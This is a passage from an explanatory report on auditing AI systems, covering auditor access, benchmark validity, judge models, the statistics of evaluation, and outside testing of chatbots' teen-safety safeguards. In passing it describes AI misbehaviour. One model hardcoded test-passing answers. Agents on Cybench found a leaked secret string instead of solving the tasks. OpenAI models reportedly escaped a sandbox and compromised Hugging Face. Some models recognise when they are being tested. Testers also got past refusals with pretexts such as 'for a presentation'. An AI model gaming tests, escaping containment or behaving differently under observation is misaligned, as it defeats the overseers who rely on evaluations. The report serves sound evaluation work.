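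Both recommendations seem sensible, but the confidence attached to each level is based on expert judgement, not a measured detection rate. For example, AAL-2 auditors are supposed to use model internals to investigate sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues' auditors had the complete models and still misjudged three out of five.

### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies have real reasons to limit auditors' access. Researchers have already worked out details of a commercial model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked report on weaknesses in the filters would help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Privacy law limits who can see some datasets, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information. Supervising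 evaluators also takes staff time, often just before a launch.

Most of the proposed answers come from other industries. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors analyse it remotely through a controlled interface, so they never hold a copy. For documents, Brundage and colleagues point to mergers, where the parties use "clean rooms" (closed physical or digital spaces for sensitive material) and "clean teams" (people who can read the material but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest). Auditors could also work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, under confidentiality agreements and with accounts that expire automatically. The company could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors so that none sees all of it.

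Companies have already accepted some of these risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details such as known vulnerabilities. This suggests that secrecy does not always prevent access, though a company may trust a government body more than a private firm with other clients in the industry.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that auditors need privacy too, because without it outsiders can't fully trust the auditors' independence or results. A company that sees the test questions could train its next model to answer them. The monitored laptops that protect the company's secrets could make this worse.

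A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor that hides data and programs even from the machine's operator. It is meant to let an auditor test a model without the auditor revealing the test or the developer revealing the model. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside commercial use. Auditors of the largest models will probably have to rely on secure rooms, contracts and vetting for some time.

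A company that refuses access also has to face a consequence. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors can. Apollo Research proposes parity, under which outside evaluators get the same kinds of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Parity makes it hard for a company to call a method impractical, because its own staff have just used it. However, it would give outsiders very little access at a company that barely examines its own models.

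### Turning access into evidence

By September 2026, key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses the remaining problem of making sure the evaluations produce useful results.

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment shows that an auditor can fail to make good use of its access. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the agent raw text completion, the agent never used it. In another case, an internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the model's hidden behavior was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that would pass the tests. The agent missed the clue and asked general questions about puzzles and code instead. Human auditors may do better, but they can also fail to understand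 the information they have.

Readers of an audit report therefore need to know what the auditor did with the access. OpenAI says in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the most useful reports state which claim the test was designed to examine and give evidence that the result is valid. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it compares with other models. For example, if an auditor obtained self-harm instructions with the filters off, that would be evidence of what the model can do but would not disprove the company's claim about its finished product.

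For some risks, auditors don't yet have a clear claim to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. On that question, even an auditor with an employee's access and all the company's files would have to rely largely on judgement. The claim about teenagers and self-harm is much easier to test, and an auditor with an unfiltered API and the company's complaint records could reach a fairly solid answer in a few weeks.

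## Testing how the system behaves

Once an auditor has a claim, a criterion and some form of access, they usually test what the system does. The US government issued a good deal of guidance on such testing in 2026, much of it still in draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or CAISSI in its latest documents) is the part of NIST that tests advanced models and writes voluntary guidance for other testers. In January it published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. The accompanying notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March.

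No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, has a guide for outside evaluators that builds on it, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide was still citing the initial draft in July.

NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective. An auditor therefore has to start by choosing a kind of test.

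### What each kind of test measures

A benchmark uses a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule to measure how often a system gives acceptable answers. It usually runs automatically. For the chatbot whose maker claims that it gives teenagers no self-harm instructions, a benchmark might consist of 200 questions that a teenager could plausibly ask and a rule for deciding which answers count as instructions. The auditor can rerun it cheaply after every update. But the items are often single messages, so the score gives little idea of how the chatbot responds when a user keeps pressing for an answer.

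Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. It shows whether a determined person can make the system fail, and roughly how much effort that takes. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the red team picks inputs it thinks are likely to cause failures. If the team finds no failures, readers learn little unless the report states how many people tried, for how long, and with what skills and access.

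Simulated conversations, which the International Network calls multi-turn evaluations, test a chatbot with a series of messages instead of one fixed prompt. The auditor can script the user's messages or have a second language model play the user, for instance a fifteen-year-old who asks for homework help and brings up self-harm twenty messages later. This shows whether the chatbot becomes less careful as a conversation goes on. The result depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one, and a language model may well write more neatly and patiently than an upset teenager.

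In a field test, one of the two main forms of study with human users, people use the system roughly as they would in everyday life. NIST combined field testing with model testing and red teaming in a pilot programme called ARIA. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe how the programme judged the systems from annotated dialogues and testers' questionnaires. They then combined these different inputs in "measurement trees", which summarise many small measurements in a few larger ones. A field test can reveal problems that no one thought to put in a benchmark. But to test the self-harm claim, an auditor could hardly recruit distressed teenagers, and would probably have to rely on adults playing the part and on records of past complaints.

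The other form is the human uplift study, which measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task compared with what they could do without it, for example by searching the internet. It is usually a randomised controlled trial. Uplift studies matter most for claims about whether a model helps people do dangerous things, because a quiz score cannot show whether a novice with the model would accomplish more in a laboratory than one without it.

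These studies need many participants. Suppose an auditor gives 50 volunteers a chatbot and internet access, and another 50 only internet access. If 42% of the first group and 30% of the second complete the task, the measured uplift is 12 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +31 points, so the study could not establish that the chatbot helped. With 500 people in each group, the same completion rates would give an interval of about 6 to 18 points.

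Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners and found methodological problems at every stage of these randomized controlled trials. For example, a company may replace its model before the study ends, and volunteers in the comparison group may use another chatbot at home. Practitioners are starting to adopt solutions such as standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure, so that later studies can repeat earlier ones.

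*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist from the social sciences. The checklist covers whether the statistics support the result, whether the AI caused the observed difference, whether the task measures the skill in question, and whether the result would hold for other people and settings. The paper adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

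Official guidance on measuring uplift, or how far AI helps people do a task, is at an earlier stage than guidance on benchmarks. The centre published a draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. The notice, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.

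### Combining tests in a TEVV-Athlon

Most claims worth auditing need more than one kind of test. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for combining tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The method has four stages, which take an organisation from its testing objectives to an assessment designed to meet them. The assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", puts a system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", and the Blocks relate to the concepts that the organisation wants to measure. NIST intends the method to work for all kinds of AI, from older statistical models to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools.

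For the teen chatbot, the auditor could start from the concept of protecting teenagers from self-harm instructions and divide it into Blocks such as the rate of harmful answers, resistance to persistent users, and whether the chatbot suggests where to get help. The Events might then be a benchmark run, a red-team session and a batch of simulated conversations. Working in this order makes it harder to choose a test just because it is available.

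Corporate Compliance Insights' *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* stresses the flexibility the method gives organisations. That flexibility makes audits harder to compare, because two auditors could build quite different assessments of the same chatbot and reach different verdicts. A company that designs its own assessment could also leave out the Block on which it expects to do badly. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

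### Stage one: setting the objective and choosing a benchmark

AI 800-2 covers a single kind of test in much more detail. It contains nine practices, which CAISI divides into three stages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one of the public responses, goes through them in order. The first stage has two practices, defining the evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks that meet them.

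The draft mainly covers capabilities, or what a model is able to do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties. The claim about teenagers concerns what the chatbot does in ordinary use, so an auditor would have to adapt some of the advice.

Defining the objective means writing down why the test is being done and exactly what it should measure. The International Network asks evaluators to give a definition precise enough to apply, list what it excludes, and measure each part separately when the property has several. For the chatbot, the auditor might score instructions, encouragement and advice on hiding injuries separately. The auditor also has to choose whether to measure average or worst-case behaviour. NIST's draft lists measuring the worst case as an emerging practice for high-stakes risks. That seems right for the chatbot, because it could be safe on average but still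 dangerous for teenagers who write in slang.

The International Network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their planned experiments before they start work on the model.

To choose a benchmark, evaluators survey the existing ones, read some of the items themselves, and record what each benchmark claims to measure and how well the evidence supports that claim. They check that the items are varied, numerous enough and suitably difficult. If the best models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer separates them. Without a baseline, such as the score people achieve, readers can't tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad.

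#### Validity

The main consideration in choosing a benchmark is its validity, or how well it measures what it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) divides validity into several parts, using the example of a test made of International Mathematical Olympiad problems. If the test is supposed to measure reasoning, evaluators should ask whether solving the problems involves all the components of reasoning and nothing else. They should also ask whether the score agrees with other tests of reasoning, predicts later performance, and carries over to other settings.

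The same questions expose weaknesses in a simple self-harm benchmark. A chatbot that refused to discuss sadness at all would get a perfect score, although it would be useless to a teenager who needed support. The auditor can correct this by adding harmless questions that the chatbot ought to answer. If every harmful question contains an obvious word such as "suicide", the benchmark may measure little more than the chatbot's ability to spot that word. And if all the questions are in English, the results may not hold for Spanish.

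Automated grading can also make a test less valid. The International Network warns that evaluators who grade by machine can end up testing whatever is easy for a machine to grade. For instance, it is much easier to check whether an answer includes a helpline number than whether the answer would help.

Many published benchmarks have poor validity. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer rigorous evaluations. According to The Decoder's report on the review, about 38% reuse data from human tests or other existing sources, which can distort the results. For example, questions from a maths exam that bans calculators use conveniently simple numbers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle harder arithmetic. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models,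 so some of the reported differences may have been due to chance.

More than 80% of the benchmarks in the review used exact-match scoring, where an answer has to match a stored one. This works for a sum or a multiple-choice question, but not for a paragraph of advice. The review covered benchmarks from research conferences, and the private tests of AI companies or specialist auditors may be better or worse. Still, an auditor should not assume a benchmark is valid just because researchers published it or many companies report scores on it.

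#### Leakage

Even a valid benchmark becomes unreliable if the model has already seen the questions. The internet text on which developers train language models can include published benchmarks and their answers, so a high score may reflect memory. On a safety benchmark, the model may have learned to refuse the published questions but still answer them when they are reworded. An auditor can check for this by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the two scores. A much worse score on the new questions would suggest that the model had seen the published ones.

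Keeping the questions private reduces the risk. In July 2026 NIST started a programme called AITE, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers do not see the test data in advance. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS) adds that the programme will at first focus on models that handle both images and text, so it will be of little use yet to an auditor of a text chatbot.

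Answers can also leak during a test if the system has tools. Cybench is a benchmark in which AI agents attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a secret string. Its tasks come from past hacking competitions, and people have posted solutions to many of them online. According to NIST, someone had also left one of the secret strings in a configuration file by mistake. CAISI's evaluators discovered that agents had found it there, so those agents would have received full marks without breaking into the software.

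### Stage two: running the test

The second stage has four practices: design the protocol, write the code, run the evaluation while tracking the results, and debug the evaluation. The protocol is the full set of procedures, including which items to use, how to word the prompts and how to score the answers. NIST's draft recommends designing it for comparability between systems, similarity to real use, reasonable cost and, where the objective requires it, the best performance a model can reach.

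These aims can conflict. If an auditor wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a single standard prompt may underestimate the model's ability, because some models do much better with a different wording. The auditor should adjust the prompts to suit each model, a process called capability elicitation. To reproduce normal use of the teen chatbot, the auditor should leave the company's instructions and filters in place, use a teen account, and vary the questions as real users would.

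An auditor who adjusts prompts has to avoid fitting them to the test questions. The International Network calls such overfitting one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the test items into three separate sets. The first, of perhaps two to five items, is for early experiments. The second, typically 70–80% of the items, is for tuning the prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% stay unused until the end, and the reported result comes only from them.

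Many settings can change a score without any change to the model itself:

- **Randomness.** A setting called temperature controls how freely the model chooses among likely words. Answers can vary even at zero, partly because of how the provider processes requests in batches.
- **Reasoning effort.** Some models let the user choose how long they work on a problem, and more effort usually improves the score and costs more.
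- **The provider.** Different firms may run the same model in different ways, for example with compressed numbers or a shorter limit on the text it can handle.
- **Safeguards.** The auditor has to record whether they were on and describe any attempt to get around them.

The advice on code comes from ordinary software engineering. Evaluators should number each version of the test, build it from separate, replaceable parts, and document what it measures. They should begin with small runs to catch mistakes before running the full test, and keep complete logs of inputs, outputs and settings. Without these, another auditor could not repeat the test or learn why a score changed.

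Debugging largely means reading transcripts. A model may score low because it misunderstood the instructions or gave a correct answer in the wrong format, or score high because it cheated. NIST advises evaluators to search transcripts for cheating, and CAISI uses a software tool to help because there are usually too many for people to read. Evaluators can also prevent some cheating by turning off internet access and running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop them from affecting other systems. But sandboxes can fail, and PYMNTS notes that NIST launched its programme after reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their results weaker evidence of how they behave in real use.

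#### Grading answers with a judge model

A benchmark of 200 questions run five times produces 1,000 answers, and simulated conversations can produce far more text, so auditors often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. They give it a rubric that sets out the conditions an answer must meet for each grade. The International Network wants evaluators to check the judge against human graders on a representative sample. This check matters because even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading failure rate.

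Suppose a judge model catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. It flags 5% of a chatbot's answers as bad. If *p* is the true share of bad answers, then:

0.90*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.05

This gives *p* = 0.03/0.88, or about 3.4%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 341 would really be bad. The judge would catch 307 of these and miss 34. It would also flag 193 good answers, so almost two in five of its flags would be wrong.

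The correction depends on knowing the judge's error rates, and a small human check leaves those rates very uncertain. If people reviewed 200 good answers and found that the judge had wrongly flagged four, the best estimate of the false-flag rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. The corrected share of bad answers would be about 5% if the false-flag rate were 0.5%, but zero if it were 5%, because false flags alone could then account for everything the judge reported. The error rates may also change with the material, so a judge that does well on short English questions may do worse on long conversations full of slang.

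False flags matter even more when failures are rare. If only one answer in 1,000 were bad, this judge would flag about 21 in every 1,000, about 20 of them wrongly. For serious harms, people should therefore read every flagged answer, as well as a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many bad answers the judge misses. Suppose an audit confirms no failures in 3,000 independent conversations. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 1.0 to 1.1 per thousand. That miss rate is tolerable if the auditor allows for it.

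Statisticians have developed ways to combine many machine grades with a smaller number of human ones. The International Network suggests one called prediction-powered inference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* lists a statistical framework from July 2025 that assesses a judge model's reliability while answering the study's main question. Such methods can make good use of human graders' time, but they still need a reliable human standard. If experienced people disagree about whether a passage counts as instructions, the auditor should first improve the rubric.

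### Stage three: analysing and reporting the results

The third stage has three practices: analyse the results statistically and state their uncertainty, share the details and data, and report suitably qualified claims. Auditors often get the statistics wrong when they ask each question several times. Repeating questions is useful because a chatbot's answers vary, but 200 questions asked five times each are not 1,000 independent observations. If a question is easy, all five answers to it are likely to be good.

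NIST's draft identifies two sources of variation that add together. A different selection of questions could have produced a different score, and so could another set of answers to the same questions. The variance of the average score is:

Var = *b*/*n* + *w*/(*nk*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *k* is the number of runs of each. The term *b* is the variance between questions, meaning how much the system's chance of success differs from one to another. The term *w* is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. For a system that gets about half the answers right, *b* might be 0.10 and *w* might be 0.15. With 200 questions and five runs:

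Var = 0.10/200 + 0.15/1,000 = 0.00065

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 2.5 percentage points. An auditor who treated the results as 1,000 independent observations would calculate a variance of 0.25/1,000 and a standard error of only 1.6 points.

This mistake can change the conclusion. Suppose two versions of a chatbot, tested on separate sets of 200 questions, score five points apart. With the wrong standard error, the threshold for statistical significance at the usual 5% level is about 4.4 points, so the auditor would conclude that one version was better. The correct threshold is about 7.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If both versions answered the same questions, the auditor could compare them question by question, which would partly cancel out the differences in difficulty.

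Unlimited runs of the same 200 questions would lower the standard error only to about 2.2 points, because the result would still depend on which questions were chosen. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would lower it to 1.6. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually spend it on new questions, while repeating some to learn whether the system fails consistently or unpredictably, a distinction the Princeton researchers stress.

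The three-way split also makes the final result less precise, because it leaves fewer questions for the final test. By the same formula, if an auditor with 200 questions kept only 50 for the final result and ran each five times, the standard error would be about 5.1 points. The International Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets used for experimenting and tuning is what typically matters. An auditor of the teen chatbot has little need to tune the prompts, so they could keep nearly all the questions for the final test.

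NIST's 2026 guidance on statistical models for benchmarks, AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is the score on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is the expected score on the wider population of questions they represent. In the example above, the standard error is about 1.2 points for benchmark accuracy, because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and 2.5 points for generalised accuracy. According to Executive Gov, NIST warns that the two need different calculations. An audit nearly always concerns generalised accuracy, because a chatbot's answers to 200 particular questions matter only as a guide to how it will answer others.

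The guidance recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST tried them on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. NIST says they also show how much of the variation comes from each source and which questions are hardest. An auditor could use this to find faulty questions, such as one that every good model gets "wrong" because the answer key is mistaken. But the calculations assume that the questions represent the population of interest. If none of the questions are in slang, an auditor can't learn from any statistical model how the chatbot responds to slang.

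A qualified claim therefore needs more than a score and a margin of error. For the teen chatbot, the auditor should also report the version and settings, where the questions came from, how the judge model compared with human graders, and which languages and kinds of conversation the test left out. NIST's draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Other researchers could then look for grading errors and failures the auditor overlooked.

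Publishing a self-harm test in full would be a mistake, because the transcripts might contain instructions that the chatbot should have withheld, and the company could train its next version on the published questions. A sensible compromise would be for the auditor to publish the rubric, the code and a small sample of harmless items, and to let a second evaluator examine the rest in confidence. The auditor could release more questions after replacing them in the test.

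## Testing a chatbot without the company's cooperation

An auditor can test a chatbot by signing up as a customer, which the company can't easily prevent even if it refuses to hand over its files or an unfiltered model. Journalists, broadcasters, academics and campaign groups audit chatbots this way, choosing the questions and publishing the results without the company's permission. They have only black-box access, usually to the finished product with its filters on.

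### Designing the test

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of this kind, on how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 core questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) sets out the method in detail.

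The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and the organisers did not select them for difficulty. The failures are therefore harder to dismiss as the result of trick questions. The test differed from ordinary use in that each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and many broadcasters had to lift technical blocks that normally keep AI assistants away from their articles.

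Testers of child safety also have to invent a user and decide the user's age and what the user reveals. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, set up accounts for three fictional thirteen-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on losing weight, and Brad wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers used each account to send ChatGPT 20 risky prompts, in conversations of up to two hours. They then repeated each prompt 20 times through the API, which produced 1,200 responses. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of these were harmful.

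Using the API made the tests easier to repeat but weakened the result. In *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, Torney, the head of AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, points out that API tests often leave out the product's safety filters, memory and parental controls. The 53% is therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT failed on real teenagers' accounts. OpenAI did not dispute the figure in the reply CBS News reported. The company said it trains ChatGPT to encourage people who mention self-harm to contact a professional or someone they trust. But a chatbot can give a hotline number and dangerous advice in the same conversation, and the researchers often got past refusals by saying the information was "for a presentation" or for a friend.

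The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, tests a chatbot by using it. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes testers who pose as curious, vulnerable and provocative teenagers, on accounts registered to that age where possible, and who often repeat a prompt.

Testers also need to record what they tested and when. The broadcasters started a new chat for every question, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and saved the text and links. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and graders judged each one by the facts known on the day it was given. ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o. By mid-October, just before the results came out, OpenAI had replaced it with a version of GPT-5.

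The answers were split among 271 journalists, who graded them without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. An inaccuracy counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Coordinators then checked every problem rated significant. This should have removed many false alarms, but it would not have caught serious errors that a journalist had overlooked. An auditor can estimate both kinds of mistake by having two people grade the same sample of answers independently.

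Publishing the method lets the company and other researchers challenge it. When Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini "high risk" for young people in 2025, Google replied that it could not review the test prompts and that some features might not have been available to under-18s, according to *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens*. The Institute now asks the company for information before testing and shares its findings before publication. It considers factual corrections but does not let companies edit or approve the report.

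### What the broadcasters found

Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the 2,709 answers they graded. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), such as a link to an article that did not support the claim, or no link at all. Inaccuracies (20%) and missing context (14%) came next. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

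Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Most of that gap came from sourcing. But for general factual accuracy, Gemini had the lowest share of significant problems (94 of 675 answers, or 14%) and ChatGPT had the highest (135 of 678, or 20%). Gemini was the worst at quoting people, with significant problems in 59 of the 290 answers that contained quotations. A single ranking would not show these differences, which matter to someone who mainly wants accurate facts.

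The results also depended heavily on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?". Although there were thousands of answers, there were only 30 core questions, so a different selection could have changed the overall figure noticeably.

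In the BBC's own part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The assistants may well have improved, but the second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, because the organisers had to fix the questions further in advance.

Reuters asked the companies for comment when the study came out, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although these describe products from more than a year earlier. Smaller studies have continued, such as the Media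 and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026), which covers the sources that ten AI systems show to people asking about public affairs in Hungary.

### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, instructions and settings for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in the preceding weeks, so it could rerun the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now.

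*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally did not give teenagers self-harm instructions. It was worse at recognising when a teenager needed help, and missed more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have referred the user to crisis support. The Institute's minimum for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%. The audit failed ChatGPT, but an auditor who had checked only for instructions would probably have passed it.

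Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, gives more detail from inside the Institute. Among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of answers before the launch and 23% afterwards, though it suggested talking to a trusted adult more often after the launch. Whether chance could explain the ten-point fall depends on the number of prompts. With 100 independent prompts in each round, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, but with 500 it would be between five and six.

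OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. Both findings could be true. The Institute measured a share of answers to its chosen prompts, while OpenAI's total could have risen because more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them mentioned a crisis. Only OpenAI has the records needed to calculate the rate across all teenage users. The before-and-after comparison also can't show that the new teen settings caused the fall, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks.

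The Institute and OpenAI disagreed most sharply about the parental alerts. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Their wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The Institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how severe a teenager's messages are. OpenAI objected that linking two accounts can take several hours. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active.

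Under either explanation, old accounts would trigger alerts and new ones would not. Fowler says that OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests, and that some failures occurred well outside that window, which counts against OpenAI's explanation. A better test would be to link new accounts, use them for a week of harmless conversation, and only then mention a crisis. If the alerts still failed, the linking delay could not be the reason. A small sample would be enough. If a dozen independent, fully linked accounts produced no alerts, the alert rate for such accounts would probably be below 22%, far too low for a parent to rely on.

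Other disagreements were about what should count as a failure. Testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI says it deliberately waits for several signals, can take up to two weeks, and applies some extra protections in the meantime. The test therefore didn't show that the system never works, but a week is a long time for a 13-year-old to go without the full safeguards. The Institute also counted it as a failure that teenagers could leave the study mode their parents had scheduled, while OpenAI said it had designed the feature to be flexible. The two sides agree on what the study mode does, so more testing can't settle that disagreement.

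Outside testers can compare companies more easily because they can put the same questions to every product. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that between November and December 2025, CCDH and CNN used accounts posing as thirteen-year-old boys to test ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and attacks on synagogues. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* counts more than 700 responses in total. Eight of the ten chatbots helped the user in more than half of their responses. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76%. With about 70 responses per chatbot, chance can't plausibly explain differences that large, though it could explain small gaps in the middle of the ranking. The results don't show whether a product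 failed because of its model, its search tool or a missing filter, which its developer would need to know to fix it.

### Account bans, legal risk and safe harbours

Posing as a teenager can break a chatbot's terms of service. OpenAI's terms, for example, require accurate information at registration and forbid users to bypass safeguards or extract output automatically. A company can close the accounts of users who break its terms. A ban would especially harm tests of safeguards that depend on account history, because the tester would lose weeks of conversations. Torney says limits on automated use make it hard to test real products at scale, and that a full assessment by hand can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed.

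Companies sometimes use the same methods on each other. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes reports that Meta's contractors used fake teen accounts to test rival chatbots. Meta can afford lawyers if a company objects to being tested, but a graduate student or small charity may drop the project. In the United States, researchers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers, and a section of copyright law that bans circumventing technical protections. It is unclear how far either law applies to prompting a chatbot, and that uncertainty can deter researchers.

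In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for such work. To stop companies from protecting only friendly researchers, a university or another trusted body could vet applicants, or the company could offer an independent appeal against suspensions. A company can't waive a prosecutor's powers or another party's right to sue, so researchers could still face legal action. Malicious users might also pose as researchers, so somebody would still have to judge whether applicants are acting in good faith.

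Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) borrows from software security, where people routinely report vulnerabilities to developers before publishing them. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports to everyone affected. The centre matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other models too. A standard report can also prevent arguments about the facts. If a report on a missed parental alert gave the times at which the accounts were linked and the conversation began, OpenAI could check its objection against its own logs.

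Adoption has been partial. By early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some legal protection for security research, but Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is the clearest case of a company adopting part of the proposal, though it is unclear whether the wording would protect a journalist or campaign group. It is hard to tell how far other companies have followed, because each sets its own terms and can rewrite them.

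Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 also offered to pay people who could defeat certain safeguards, such as those meant to stop a chatbot from helping with biological weapons. Both companies selected the participants and restricted what they could test, so neither scheme would have covered someone posing as a depressed thirteen-year-old.

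## Who may audit, who pays, and how independence is protected

A broadcaster or campaign group that tests a chatbot through an ordinary account can publish whatever it finds. An auditor who wants to read a company's internal test reports or examine an unreleased model needs the company's permission. The company usually also chooses the auditor, often pays for the audit, and can choose a different auditor the next year. An auditor who expects to lose the work after a harsh report has a reason to write a milder one, even if nobody at the company applies pressure.

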